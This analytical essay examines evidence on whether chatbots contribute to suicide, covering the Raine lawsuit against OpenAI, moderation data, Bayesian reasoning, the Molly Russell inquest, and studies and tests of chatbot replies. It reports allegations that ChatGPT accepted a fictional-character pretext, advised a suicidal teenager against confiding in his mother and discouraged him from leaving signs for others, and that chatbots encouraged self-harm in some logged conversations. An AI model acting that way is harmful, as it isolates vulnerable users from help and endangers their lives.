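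In *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025), OpenAI objects that the family quoted "selective portions of his chats that require more context", but it does not claim that the exchanges are fake. The objection is reasonable, because at one point in the complaint the lawyers replace a reply with a bracketed note that ChatGPT initially resisted and provided crisis resources. Adam then said that he was working on a fictional character, and ChatGPT went on to answer him. A reader needs the missing words to judge how firm the refusal was. But more context can also make a reply look worse. ChatGPT's acceptance of the fictional character is harder to excuse if Adam had already told it that he was suicidal, as the lawyers allege.

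The complaint's statistics are less informative than they look. According to the complaint, ChatGPT mentioned suicide 1,275 times and Adam mentioned it 213 times, a ratio of six to one. Some imbalance is expected because chatbots usually write much longer messages than their users. The count also presumably includes every time ChatGPT gave the full name of the American crisis line, the 988 Suicide and Crisis Lifeline, so it rises both when the chatbot encourages suicide and when it tries to prevent it.

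The lawyers also report that OpenAI's moderation system, which scores messages for harmful content, flagged 377 messages for self-harm. Fewer than half of these (181) scored above 50%, and 23 scored above 90%. The trend is more informative than the totals. Flagged messages rose from two or three a week in December to over 20 a week by April, though part of this rise may reflect heavier use, since Adam was spending nearly four hours a day on ChatGPT by March. The system could also miss obvious danger, as when it gave a score of 0% to the last image he uploaded, a photograph of his preparations.

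The lawyers write that OpenAI's systems tracked the crisis "in real-time", but they describe what an analysis of whole conversations "would have revealed", which suggests that nobody ran one. OpenAI offers its moderation tool to outside developers, so anyone with the messages could have scored them after Adam's death. Only the company's internal records can show which scores existed while he was alive and whether any employee saw them.

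OpenAI's main statistic has problems too. The company said in its court filing that ChatGPT had directed Adam to seek help more than 100 times, according to a Bloomberg report carried by Insurance Journal (2025). The Washington Post analyzed account data provided by the family's lawyers and found 74 warnings against suicide, according to The Free Press Journal's *Here's What A Teen Spoke To ChatGPT*. Both figures could be right, because advice to talk to a trusted adult may count as a direction to seek help but not as a suicide warning. Adam's father also noticed the help-line messages "again and again" when he read the chat, according to a New York Times report reproduced by the AI Incident Database. So there is little dispute that ChatGPT pointed Adam to help.

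The more important dispute is about the replies in between. In late March, according to the complaint, ChatGPT told Adam that it was "honestly wise" to avoid opening up to his mother for now. A few minutes later he wrote that he wanted to leave evidence of his plans where someone would find it and stop him. ChatGPT allegedly asked him not to and said, "Let's make this space the first place where someone actually sees you." If the full log confirms this exchange, it is strong evidence for the conduct claim, however many times ChatGPT also referred him to a help line.

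OpenAI also argues that Adam was at risk before he used ChatGPT. Its filing cites his statement to ChatGPT that he had already had recurring suicidal thoughts for several years. The family's complaint also quotes him as writing, the day before he died, that he had been suicidal since he was about 11. So ChatGPT almost certainly did not start his suicidal thoughts. It could still have contributed to his death, because he had lived with them for about five years and died after seven months of regular use. But other things had happened recently too. He had told ChatGPT that his grandmother and his dog had died, and OpenAI says he was taking medication known to worsen suicidal thoughts in some people (reported by Storyboard18, citing TechCrunch).

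Adam also told ChatGPT that he had repeatedly sought help from people he trusted, according to OpenAI's account in MLex's *OpenAI answers US chatbot safety complaint from family of Adam Raine* (2025). In one message in the complaint, he says he tried to let his mother see an injury and she didn't mention it, though she may well not have noticed. OpenAI can argue that other chances to save him failed for reasons unrelated to ChatGPT. His parents can answer that a boy who still hoped someone would intervene might have been saved, which would make any reply that discouraged him especially harmful.

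Jay Edelson, the family's lead lawyer, says that OpenAI has no explanation for the final hours, when ChatGPT allegedly answered practical questions about Adam's preparations. His colleague Eli Wade-Scott told PolitiFact that ChatGPT was the last thing Adam talked to. That would be true of many heavy users, whatever the chatbot's effect on them. The timing may matter more, because in the complaint's excerpts Adam had been talking about a date in August, and he died in April. The full log might show whether he abandoned the August date before or after ChatGPT's replies on the last night.

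| Question in the Raine case | What the full log could settle | What it would leave open |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Did the family quote the replies fairly? | Almost everything, if the log is complete | The content of any deleted chats |
| How often did ChatGPT point to help? | The number, once both sides agree on what to count | Whether Adam contacted anyone as a result |
| Which came first, the risk or the chatbot? | When he first told ChatGPT, and what he wrote about earlier years | When the thoughts began, which needs medical records and witnesses |
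| Did OpenAI know at the time? | What its systems received | What they flagged, and who saw it |
| Did medication or bereavement play a part? | What he wrote about them | Doses, dates and their effect on him |
| Would better replies have saved him? | Whether his plans changed after particular replies | What he would have done otherwise |

One of the family's later allegations is almost entirely about OpenAI's internal decisions. Their amended complaint, as summarized in *News Alert* (2025), alleges that, before Adam's death, the company twice removed safeguards against suicide to increase engagement. The log might show that ChatGPT's replies became more dangerous around the time the rules changed, but a court would need internal documents and testimony to find out why OpenAI changed them.

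### How much should a log change an estimate?

The last row of the table is the hardest, because nobody can observe what Adam would have done after different replies. An investigator can only estimate how likely it is that the actual replies contributed. Bayes' rule gives a way to combine the evidence:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior odds are the odds that the chatbot contributed, before considering a new piece of evidence. The likelihood ratio is the probability of that evidence if the chatbot contributed, divided by its probability if the chatbot did not. A ratio of 1 leaves the odds unchanged, and the further the ratio is from 1, the more the odds should change.

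Suppose first that a log shows only that someone who died by suicide had discussed suicide with a chatbot. In this example, where all the numbers are illustrative, the prior probability that the chatbot contributed to the death is 10%, or odds of 1 to 9. If the chatbot contributed, the chance that the log contains talk of suicide is 90%. If it did not, the chance is still 60%, because suicidal people who confide in a chatbot may well discuss suicide with it whatever its effect on them. The likelihood ratio is 0.9 / 0.6, or 1.5, which raises the odds to 1 to 6 and the probability to about 14%.

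The log might also show that the user was about to tell a parent, that the chatbot advised against it, and that the user then dropped the idea. Among people who discussed suicide with a chatbot, this sequence might appear in 30% of the logs where the chatbot contributed and 3% of those where it did not. That likelihood ratio of 10 would raise the odds that the chatbot contributed from 1:6 to 10:6, a probability of about 63%. A short sequence like this can therefore be much stronger evidence than months of dark conversation.

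The same reasoning applies to evidence that favours OpenAI. OpenAI trains ChatGPT to refer users to help when they mention suicide, so a long log will contain many referrals whether or not other replies did harm. The referrals count in OpenAI's favour when its conduct is judged, but they are weak evidence that ChatGPT did not contribute to a user's suicide or self-harm.

Readers of a long log may also be tempted to search for its worst line. If one reply in 1,000 is dreadful, a log with 5,000 replies has a better than 99% chance of containing at least one. Such a reply is still a fault, but finding one is little evidence of why the person died unless it came when it could have mattered. Several similar replies from one night are not independent evidence, so it would also be wrong to multiply the odds by ten for each of them.

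The weakest part of the calculation is the prior. People who agree about every message in a log can still disagree about whether the chatbot contributed to the death, because they started from different priors. Someone who thinks chatbots hardly ever contribute to suicides might start from odds of 1 to 99, and the same two pieces of evidence would then raise the probability to only 13%.

A chat log allows one experiment that was impossible in Michelle Carter's case. If OpenAI has kept the relevant model, engineers could give it the conversation up to a certain point and generate the next reply a thousand times, then do the same with a safer model. This would help show whether a better design would have produced a better reply. It wouldn't show how the person would have responded to a different reply, and every later message in the real log was partly an answer to the original one.

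### The inquest into Molly Russell's death

A British coroner has used a technology company's records to decide what contributed to a child's death. Molly Russell was 14 when she died in London in November 2017. At the inquest in September 2022, the court heard that she had saved, shared or liked 16,300 Instagram posts in her last six months, and that 2,100 of them, about one in eight, were related to depression, self-harm or suicide (The National (2022)). The court also watched 17 clips she had viewed and heard about emails from Pinterest, an image-sharing site, suggesting "10 depression pins you might like".

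A girl who is already depressed may look for posts about depression, so the 2,100 posts could partly be a result of her illness. Pinterest had probably chosen the suggestions in its emails based on her earlier activity, but its own system sent them. The emails are therefore better evidence of the company's conduct, though there were far fewer of them.

The coroner, Andrew Walker, concluded that Molly had died by harming herself while suffering from depression and "the negative effects of online content" (Leigh Day's *Molly Russell's family call for urgent changes to online safety* (2022)). Walker, who had seen the records, said that the content had contributed to her death "in a more than minimal way", as CYP Now reports. This finding is weaker than many people assume, because a factor can contribute more than minimally to a death that would have happened without it. Walker therefore did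 not have to decide whether Molly would have lived if she had never seen the posts.

According to the Good Law Project, a British campaign group, the coroner also declined to record Molly's death as suicide because he thought it would not be safe. Her case is therefore close to a verified death from self-harm, but citing the inquest as proof that Instagram caused a suicide goes further than the coroner did.

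An inquest suits this question better than a lawsuit in some ways, because the coroner has to establish how someone died and nobody has to win damages. Walker could name both depression and online content without assigning a percentage to either. He then sent the government and the companies six recommendations, including separate platforms for children and adults (BBC's *Molly Russell*). The companies had to reply by 8 December 2022 with planned actions or reasons for taking none (European Audiovisual Observatory). In the United States, coroners and medical examiners normally classify a death without such a public hearing, which is partly why the families there depend on civil courts.

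### Studies of donated chat logs

Most early research on chatbots and mental health crises did not use the conversations themselves. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) mentions a review of psychiatrists' case notes that found 38 patients for whom a chatbot may have played a harmful role. Case notes can supply a diagnosis, but they contain only what a patient told the doctor about the chatbot. Moore and colleagues instead collected chat logs from 19 people, with 391,562 messages in 4,761 conversations, mostly with GPT-4o.

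The researchers sorted the messages with 28 labels, such as "user expresses suicidal thoughts" or "chatbot claims to be sentient". A language model applied the labels because there were too many messages to label by hand. On a sample of 560 messages, its labels matched the majority judgment of human readers 78% of the time. The model marked 81 messages as expressing thoughts of suicide or self-harm, and two researchers who checked them all confirmed 69. This check removed false alarms but could not find messages the model had missed, such as any that used an unusual euphemism, so the true number may be higher.

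After these 69 messages, the chatbot acknowledged the user's painful feelings in 66% of cases and discouraged self-harm or referred the user to outside help in 56%. It encouraged or facilitated self-harm in about 10% (roughly seven cases). One of the 19 users died by suicide while exchanging messages with the chatbot. The paper gives two different figures, 17% and 33%, for the share of cases in which the chatbot encouraged violent thoughts.

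These results support the conduct claim. Chatbots did sometimes encourage self-harm in real conversations, and journalists had independently confirmed some of the events described in the logs. But the 10% is not a failure rate for chatbots in general, because Moore and colleagues recruited people who reported psychological harm, many of them through a support group called the Human Line Project. They also left out eight logs in other languages, logs they could not easily process, and any that showed no sign of delusions. The 69 messages came from at most 19 people, a few of whom could have written most of them.

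The sample also limits how much the study can contribute to a likelihood ratio. It helps estimate the numerator, which is how often a kind of reply appears in the logs of people who came to harm. Estimating the denominator requires logs from similar people who did not come to harm, and the study has none. If chatbots flatter those people just as much, flattery is not evidence that a chatbot contributed to harm, even though it appears throughout the harmful conversations. Moore and colleagues make no causal claim and call for studies that follow users over time.

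### Who can read the logs

Families usually need access to the person's device or account to read a log. Some never think to look, and Reiley learned of her daughter's conversations by chance. The company may have a fuller copy, along with moderation scores and records of which model the person used, but outsiders generally need its cooperation or a court order to see them.

A chat log filed in court may still be closed to the public. OpenAI filed the Raine transcripts under seal, saying that it wanted to limit the sensitive evidence it made public. On 17 December 2025, it wrote that the family had chosen to keep only part of them sealed. That month, a Washington Post article quoted by Currier (2025) reported that the full conversations in the death lawsuits were not public. Readers could compare the family's excerpts with the company's description, but could not check either against the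 full text.

A recent ruling in a homicide case may make such secrecy harder to keep. In February 2026 an 18-year-old killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in British Columbia. *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (Owen, 2026) reports that OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, fought to keep the chat logs secret in the lawsuits that followed, and that Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley ruled against them. She ruled on 3 December and set the release for 8 December, according to *Judge Orders OpenAI to Release Tumbler Ridge Shooter's ChatGPT Logs* (Faisal, 2026). She rejected an argument based on a federal law that protects stored communications, but allowed narrow redactions, which the plaintiffs had requested, for identifying details and guidance on making weapons. A court could handle a suicide case similarly, by removing any description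 of a method and leaving the rest readable.

Regulators can have trouble getting records too. British Columbia's privacy commissioner ordered OpenAI to produce documents about the same shooting, and the company asked a court to review the order (The Canadian Press' *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order for details of Tumbler Ridge shooting* (2026)).

Privacy is a serious reason for caution, even when it also suits the company. People tell chatbots things they have told nobody else, and they write about friends and relatives who never agreed to appear in a court file. Two ChatGPT users sued OpenAI in September 2026, alleging that it had let "strangers" at other companies review millions of conversations without consent (Law360's *OpenAI Users Say 'Strangers' Review Millions Of Private Chats*). Removing names may not be enough to protect someone whose log runs to 1,800 pages, since the jobs,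 illnesses and journeys it describes could identify them. Moore and colleagues removed identifying details and chose not to publish their logs in full, which protects the participants but prevents other researchers from fully checking the labels against the conversations.

Moore and colleagues want companies to share anonymised records of harmful and borderline cases with independent researchers and health authorities through secure repositories. To help judge whether chatbots contribute to suicide and self-harm, those repositories should also include logs from people who told a chatbot that they were suicidal and came to no harm. Support groups and lawyers rarely see these logs, but the companies have many of them.

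## Whether chatbots change the number of suicides

Many ChatGPT users would die by suicide every week even if the chatbot had no effect on anyone. OpenAI said in September 2026 that it had 1.2 billion weekly users. The World Health Organization (WHO) put the age-adjusted global suicide rate for 2021 at 8.9 per 100,000 people, according to the International Association for Suicide Prevention's *New WHO Suicide Data Reaffirms Urgent Need for Global Prevention Efforts* (2025). At a rate of about 9, a group of 1.2 billion people would have 108,000 suicides a year, or roughly 2,080 a week. WHO's *Mental Health, Brain Health and Substance Use* suggests that for each adult who dies by suicide, more than 20 others may attempt it. At that ratio, more than two million people in the group would attempt suicide each year.

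This calculation assumes that ChatGPT users die by suicide at the same rate as everyone else, and that the same people use it all year. Neither assumption is exactly true. Small children rarely use ChatGPT and very rarely die by suicide, so leaving them out raises the expected number. Suicide rates also differ between countries, so the expected number depends on where the users live. But even if the true figure were half as large, about 1,000 users would die by suicide in an average week for reasons unrelated to the chatbot.

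Some of them would have talked to ChatGPT about suicide. If one in 20 had (an invented share), they would have left more than 5,000 such chat logs a year, even if ChatGPT had contributed to none of the deaths. The plaintiffs' lawyers in San Francisco had counted about two dozen lawsuits by July, which is too few to show that ChatGPT raises the suicide rate.

The calculation doesn't show that ChatGPT is harmless either. If ChatGPT raised its users' risk by 1%, it would cause about 1,080 extra deaths a year, and if it lowered the risk by 1%, it would prevent about as many. The lawsuits are consistent with both. The base rate is also of little use in judging a particular death once someone has read the chat log, because a reply in which ChatGPT talked a person out of seeking help is evidence about that person, however many other users died that week.

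### The same argument about Dungeons & Dragons

In the 1980s, American campaigners accused Dungeons & Dragons, a tabletop game in which players improvise fantasy adventures, of driving teenagers to suicide. The best known was Patricia Pulling, who blamed the game for her son's death and founded a group called Bothered About Dungeons & Dragons. In *Game Hysteria and the Truth*, Stackpole (1989) responded by estimating how many players would die by suicide at the average rate for their age. The rate for Americans aged 15 to 24 had varied between 11.7 and 12.8 per 100,000, so Pulling's own figure of 4 million players implied 468 to 512 suicides a year. Pulling had listed 125 deaths by 1987, about half of which were suicides.

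Stackpole designed games for a living, so he had a stake in the answer, but his multiplication is correct. His comparison was a little careless, because he wrote that even four times the deaths on Pulling's list would not equal one year's expected suicides. Four times 125 is 500, which is within the range he gave. His statement is true only if the murders on the list are left out.

The argument works well against the claim that so many deaths could not be a coincidence. Stackpole went further and suggested that the statistics supported the opposite of Pulling's claim. Cardwell (1994), in *The Attacks on Role-Playing Games*, argued similarly from an expected figure of 1,060 player suicides a year. He wrote that the numbers were really an argument that gaming prevents suicide, then added, "Of course it does neither." His 1,060 is exactly a fifth of the 5,300 annual suicides he gives for the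 age group, so he seems to have assumed that one in five young Americans played. He also calls 64 suicides a quarter of 128 cases, when they are half.

Neither comparison can show that the game protected anyone, because Pulling's list contained only the cases that reached her. If players had been dying at twice the normal rate, about 1,000 a year, her list might have been just as short. Likewise, comparing two dozen lawsuits with 108,000 expected deaths can't show that ChatGPT saves lives.

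Checking the individual cases weakened the accusation more. In 1985 Pulling's group and an ally petitioned the US government for warning labels and submitted nine cases. Cardwell reports that one had no name, date or place, and another was an accident. In three more, the parents said the game had nothing to do with the death, and three others involved children of the group's own members. The Consumer Product Safety Commission decided the connection was too weak to justify a label.

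Stackpole also cites a study by S. Kenneth Schonberg, a New York doctor, of more than 700 adolescents who had attempted suicide. He found no case in which a role-playing game appeared to be a reason. If such games had been a reason in even 1% of attempts, and the patients would have mentioned it, the chance of finding no case among 700 would have been less than one in 1,000. A later study, *Personalities of Players of Dungeons and Dragons* (Carter and Lester, 1998), provides much weaker evidence. It found that 20 male players had no more suicidal thoughts on average than undergraduates in general, but a sample that small would reveal only a large difference.

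### What OpenAI's 0.15% measures

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025) estimates that about 0.15% of the people who use ChatGPT in a given week have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent, and that about 0.05% of messages contain explicit or implicit signs of suicidal thoughts or intent. If the first share still holds for 1.2 billion users, that is 1.8 million people a week. OpenAI doesn't seem to have replaced the estimate, and *I Just Don't Want to Be a Burden* (Varadarajan, Fishbein and colleagues, November 2026), a study of people who turn to chatbots for emotional support, still relied on it.

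OpenAI defined in detail what counts as a sign of risk, had outside mental health experts review the definitions, and used them to estimate how often such signs occur in real conversations. It warns that the numbers "may change materially" as its methods and users change. The main difficulty in making these estimates is that such conversations are rare. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 0.10% of users show these signs, and that the detection system catches 80% of them and wrongly flags 0.07% of everyone else. It would then report 0.15%, and nearly half of the users it flagged would be false alarms.

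The definition of a mental health conversation matters even more. In *Prevalence of Mental Health Discussions in Publicly Available Generative AI Conversations*, McBain, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used a language model to sort 620,699 public ChatGPT conversations. The share about mental health was 0.21% when they counted only real people explicitly seeking help with a psychological problem, and 4.90%, about 23 times as high, when they counted any conversation that touched on the subject. In a check against human readers, a third of the conversations the model had flagged were false alarms.

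So the headline figure of a million suicidal ChatGPT users could be far too high or far too low. Even an exact count would not show whether ChatGPT had made those people suicidal. Almost everyone who contacts a suicide crisis line is in distress, but that doesn't mean crisis lines cause distress. The same 0.15% could appear whether ChatGPT was attracting people who were already in danger, putting people in danger, or helping them.

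OpenAI also reported that an update to its GPT-5 model reduced unsatisfactory replies about suicide and self-harm by an estimated 65%. On more than 1,000 deliberately difficult test conversations, the updated model followed the company's rules 91% of the time, up from 77%. These figures are relevant to the conduct claim, but OpenAI wrote the rules itself. The clinicians who rated replies agreed only 71% to 77% of the time, so a different panel might well have given different scores. The company did not report what happened to the users afterwards.

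### Relative risk and the share of deaths a chatbot causes

Testing the rate claim requires a comparison between chatbot users and similar people who don't use one. Epidemiologists usually express the result as a relative risk:

RR = suicide rate among users ÷ suicide rate among comparable non-users

An RR of 1 means no difference. If the chatbot is the only relevant difference between the groups, the share of users' suicides in excess of the number expected without it is the attributable fraction:

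attributable fraction = (RR − 1) ÷ RR

Suppose that 12 of every 100,000 users die by suicide in a year, and 10 of every 100,000 comparable non-users. The relative risk (RR) is 1.2, and the attributable fraction is 0.2 ÷ 1.2, or about 17%, which is two of the 12 deaths.

At an RR of 2, the attributable fraction is one half. Above 2, the exposure more likely than not caused a given death, which is why some American courts use a doubled-risk rule. In the earlier example, where 20 deaths were expected, 30 deaths give an RR of 1.5 and 45 give 2.25.

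The rule is unreliable when a product might both cause and prevent deaths. Suppose again that 10 people in 100,000 would die without a chatbot. The chatbot saves four of them and leads to the deaths of six others, so 12 people die. The RR is still 1.2 and the formula still gives 17%, but the chatbot contributed to half of the deaths. An RR below 2 is therefore poor evidence that a chatbot did not contribute to a particular death. An RR above 2 is also weak evidence that it did if the users were already at higher risk than the comparison group.

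### Why a small effect would be hard to see

ChatGPT has so many users that a researcher with complete records could detect a 1% increase in suicides among them. If each death is independent of the others, an expected total of 108,000 would typically vary by about 330 from year to year by chance. A 1% increase would add 1,080 deaths, more than three times that variation. The main obstacle would be showing that ChatGPT caused the increase.

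The larger problem is confounding. People who use chatbots heavily differ from other people in ways that also affect their risk of suicide. *Generative AI Use and Depressive Symptoms Among US Adults* surveyed 20,847 people and found that the odds of at least moderate depression were 30% higher among those who used generative AI daily. If, for example, 20% of non-users are depressed, odds 30% higher would mean that about 24.5% of daily users are. If depressed people are also ten times as likely as others to die by suicide, the suicide rate among daily users would be about 15% higher than among non-users even if AI had no effect on anyone, and a real effect of 1% would be too small to notice beside that difference.

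Researchers can remove this distortion by comparing depressed users only with depressed non-users. But if heavy chatbot use makes some people depressed, this comparison also leaves out part of the harm they are trying to measure. To decide whether to adjust for depression, they need to know whether it began before or after the heavy chatbot use.

*Generative Artificial Intelligence Use and Adolescent Mental Health* (Nagata, Hur and colleagues, 2026), a review, describes a study that followed Chinese adolescents over time. Anxiety and depression predicted later dependence on AI, but dependence on AI did not predict worse mental health later. This supports the view that distress drives chatbot use more than chatbot use causes distress. However, this is one study, and an average across ordinary adolescents could easily miss serious harm to a few.

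National and global suicide statistics don't help much either. IASP reports that the global rate fell from 9.0 to 8.9 per 100,000 between 2019 and 2021, while the number of deaths rose from 703,000 to 727,000. Both changes happened before ChatGPT's release in November 2022, and the fall in the rate is about the size of the 1% effect in the example. The American rate rose by 37% between 2000 and 2018, according to Varadarajan and colleagues, and has stayed near record levels since. Because the rate was already high without chatbots, today's high rate doesn't by itself show that they are to blame.

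### What randomised trials have measured

A randomised trial deals with confounding by assigning people to groups at random, so depressed people are about equally common in each group. Fang and colleagues published the best-known trial of ordinary chatbot use, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use*, in 2025. It measured loneliness, time spent with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use. It did not set out to measure suicidal thoughts or behaviour.

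The design also limits what the trial can show about chatbots in general. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025), a joint paper by OpenAI and MIT on the same project, lists the comparisons that the researchers registered in advance. They compared a lively voice chatbot with a neutral voice chatbot and a text chatbot, and personal conversations with impersonal and open-ended ones. Everyone in these comparisons used a chatbot, so the trial could show whether one kind of chatbot left people lonelier than another, but not whether people would have been better off without a chatbot.

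The joint paper also analysed more than 3 million conversations. According to the summary in *Generative AI Use and Depressive Symptoms Among US Adults*, some people who used ChatGPT for long periods every day showed signs of dependence and had less contact with others, while brief use was associated with better well-being. These people chose how much to use it, so confounding is a problem here too.

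Kuta, Novak and colleagues (2026), in *Effectiveness of a Fully Automated Mobile Therapeutic Versus a General Chatbot*, describe a smaller trial with a better comparison. They randomly assigned 185 adults to a therapy chatbot, to ChatGPT, or to a group that only filled in questionnaires, and measured depression, anxiety and well-being. The trial was too small to detect an effect on suicides. At a rate of 9 per 100,000 people a year, about one suicide would be expected across 60 year-long trials of this size.

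A trial in the general population would need about 260,000 people in each group for a year to have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling of the suicide rate, by the usual standard of statistical significance. Detecting a 10% increase would take roughly 18 million in each group. Suicidal thoughts and attempts are much more common, so researchers can study those instead, but a change in thoughts doesn't always mean a matching change in deaths.

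### Health records and surveys

Moore and colleagues mention a Danish review of 38 psychiatric patients whom a chatbot may have harmed. The researchers found these patients by searching the records of nearly 54,000 patients for words such as "chatbot" and "ChatGPT", according to Aarhus University's *New research*. Delusions were the most common problem. Six of the 38 cases concerned suicidal thoughts or self-harm.

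Søren Dinesen Østergaard, the psychiatrist who led the study, calls these cases "the tip of the iceberg". He is probably right that there are more, because nobody had systematically asked the patients about chatbots, and doctors and nurses made a note only if they thought the subject worth recording. But the study probably missed good experiences too. The team found 32 patients who used chatbots in ways that seemed constructive, such as for company or to understand their symptoms, and staff have less reason to write a note about a patient who is doing well. The researchers say the study does not demonstrate a causal link. It also can't give a rate, because it doesn't show how many of the 54,000 patients used a chatbot.

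*AI-Related Stress and Suicidal Tendencies in a Primary Care Cohort*, a much smaller study, did assess suicidality with a standard clinical scale. It audited 28 patients at a Nigerian clinic, 12 of whom reported stress related to AI. Three said their suicidal thoughts had worsened after a distressing exchange in which they felt rejected or dismissed by a chatbot. Most of the lawsuits concern the opposite fault, a chatbot that agreed too readily, so a company that made its chatbot colder might replace one kind of harm with another. But with only three such patients and no comparison group, this finding is little more than a reason for further research.

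In a survey reported in *AI Chatbot Use and Disclosure for Mental Health*, McBain, Cantor and colleagues (2026) found that almost a fifth of Americans aged 12 to 21 had asked chatbots for mental health advice, up by nearly half from a year earlier. Most of them had told nobody. If a family finds such conversations after a young person's death, the fact that they took place is therefore fairly ordinary, even if their content was terrible.

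Nagata and colleagues describe the most alarming survey result. Of 3,466 American adolescents, 14.7% said that a chatbot had encouraged them to harm themselves, and 13.0% said that one had encouraged suicidal thoughts. If these answers are accurate, chatbots have encouraged self-harm or suicidal thoughts in a very large number of conversations. But nobody checked the answers against chat logs. A teenager might count a sympathetic reply or a role-play scene as encouragement, and some teenagers give joke answers to surveys. Even if only a tenth of the self-harm reports were accurate, about one adolescent in 70 would have received such encouragement, which would still be a serious failure. Nagata and colleagues conclude that the current evidence does not point to chatbots as a direct cause of suicidal thoughts or behaviour.

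Varadarajan and colleagues surveyed 202 adults who had recent mental health problems and had used AI for emotional support. Most were already receiving care, and the most common reason they gave for turning to AI was not wanting to burden other people. Those who had thought about suicide in the past year reported more harmful behaviour by chatbots and more reliance on them than the others did. People with suicidal thoughts have more of the conversations in which a chatbot can make a dangerous mistake, so the survey would probably find this pattern whether or not chatbots had made some of them worse.

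### Tests of what chatbots reply

Researchers can test a chatbot's replies without waiting for anyone to come to harm. Nepal, Heo and colleagues (2026), in *What do AI chatbots do after users decline therapeutic redirection*, ran 2,550 scripted conversations with 17 chatbots in September 2026. The simulated user disclosed suicidal thoughts, refused each suggestion of outside help, up to ten times, and then changed the subject to medieval history. Every chatbot recommended help, and in 99.7% of conversations the recommendation came in the first reply.

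The chatbots differed widely in how long they kept recommending outside help after the user first refused it. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 almost always stopped at once, while Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash continued through an average of 9.94 refusals out of ten. In all five comparisons the researchers could make between two versions of a chatbot, the newer version stopped sooner. The chatbots that stopped soonest were also the most likely to present themselves as the user's source of support, which is worrying if the user is avoiding everyone else.

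The most persistent chatbot was not clearly the safest. After the change of subject, Gemini 3.7 Flash asked about the user's safety in only 0.7% of its replies. The Claude models rarely repeated the referral but asked about safety in nearly every reply while the user was refusing help. The chatbots asked what was stopping the user from getting help in only 2% of the replies that urged it. Nepal and colleagues say that nobody knows how persistent a chatbot should be. The survey by Varadarajan and colleagues suggests one reason for caution, since people with more severe problems were less keen on a chatbot that escalates to crisis services.

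The scripted user also spoke openly about suicide, and chatbots have more trouble with hints. Zuromski, Meagher and colleagues (2026), in *AI chatbots and youth suicide risk*, cite a test in which chatbots responded inappropriately to indirect signs of suicidal thinking at least 20% of the time. They add that teenagers often disclose such thoughts indirectly and over several messages, so a near-perfect score on explicit statements may be least informative about teenagers, the users parents worry about most.

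How a chatbot responds to questions about suicide also depends on how a person reaches it. In *Suicide-Related Responses From AI Chatbots Through Application Programming Interfaces and Consumer-Facing Apps*, Cantor, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested five chatbots in March 2026 with 30 questions about suicide. They asked each chatbot every question 100 times through its app or website and 100 times through the programming interface that other companies use to build products, collecting 30,000 replies. Clinicians had rated how risky each question was to answer. The chatbots directly answered the riskiest questions 4.6% of the time in the apps and websites and 24.8% of the time through the programming interface.

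A direct answer isn't always harmful. For example, the researchers counted advice to call a crisis line as a direct answer to a question about what to do about suicidal thoughts. For the most dangerous questions, though, fewer direct answers are probably better, and the apps seem to have safeguards that the underlying models lack. An engineer who replayed a dead user's conversation through the programming interface to see what the model would have said could therefore get worse replies than the app would have given.

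None of these tests involves a person at risk. They are good evidence of how chatbots behave, including whether a new version behaves differently from an old one. To estimate how chatbots affect the number of suicides, researchers would also need to know how people respond to each kind of reply.

### Evidence of benefit

Zuromski and colleagues cite a survey of adult students who used an AI companion, 3% of whom reported that it had prevented them from attempting suicide. If that were true of even a small fraction of chatbot users worldwide, the benefit would be enormous. But the students are making a claim about what they would have done without the chatbot, and it deserves the same scrutiny as a bereaved parent's claim that a chatbot led to a death. The survey is also biased because it excludes any students who died because of a chatbot, and a larger sample wouldn't fix this. Lawsuits have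 the opposite bias, because suicides that a chatbot prevented don't lead to lawsuits.

Clinical trials provide some evidence of a benefit, but mostly for people at low risk. Varadarajan and colleagues note that trials of specialised therapy chatbots report reduced symptoms in people with mild to moderate problems, and tend to exclude anyone in acute danger. This exclusion protects participants, but it also means the trials provide the least evidence about the people most likely to die by suicide.

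A referral from a chatbot may do less good than companies hope. In a study of adults who had used chatbots in a crisis, also cited by Zuromski and colleagues, none reported calling a crisis line after the chatbot suggested one, and some found the suggestion distressing. Zuromski and colleagues work for Crisis Text Line, an American charity whose human counsellors answer text messages, so they have a professional stake in services run by people. They nevertheless write that these text services reduce distress in the short term, but that there is insufficient evidence that they reduce suicidal thoughts or behaviour among young people. It would be inconsistent to dismiss a possible benefit of chatbots for lack of the same evidence.

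### Which studies measured suicidal behaviour

Hardly any of this research measured the outcome that the rate claim is about.

| Study | People studied | Comparison without a chatbot | Suicidal thoughts or behaviour |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* | Volunteers in a randomised trial | No | Not among the main outcomes |
| Kuta and colleagues | 185 adults in a randomised trial | Yes | Not among the main outcomes |
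| Aarhus University | Nearly 54,000 psychiatric patients | No | Only where staff had recorded them in a note mentioning a chatbot |
| *AI-Related Stress and Suicidal Tendencies in a Primary Care Cohort* | 28 clinic patients | No | Yes, with a clinical scale |
| Varadarajan and colleagues | 202 adults who had used AI for support | No | Thoughts in the past year, used to compare participants |
| Nepal and colleagues | None (simulated users) | No | No |
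| Cantor and colleagues | None (test questions) | No | No |

Zuromski and colleagues found no study that had tracked young chatbot users' suicide risk over time. They propose recruiting adolescents who already have suicidal thoughts, for example after a hospital stay, and asking them several times a day about their mood and whom they had turned to for support. With the participants' consent, researchers could match these answers to their chat logs. Such a study could show whether suicidal thoughts tend to increase before or after a long conversation, though it would probably be too small to measure a change in suicide deaths.

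A company could run a much larger study. OpenAI would need fewer than 18 million people in each group if it focused on the users its systems flag. Suppose that 500 of every 100,000 flagged users die by suicide within a year, an invented figure. OpenAI would then need about 300,000 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a 10% reduction, and by its own estimate it has about 1.8 million such users in a week. It would be wrong to give anyone replies that the company believes are worse, but companies often release updates in stages, and OpenAI could choose at random which flagged users get a safety improvement first.

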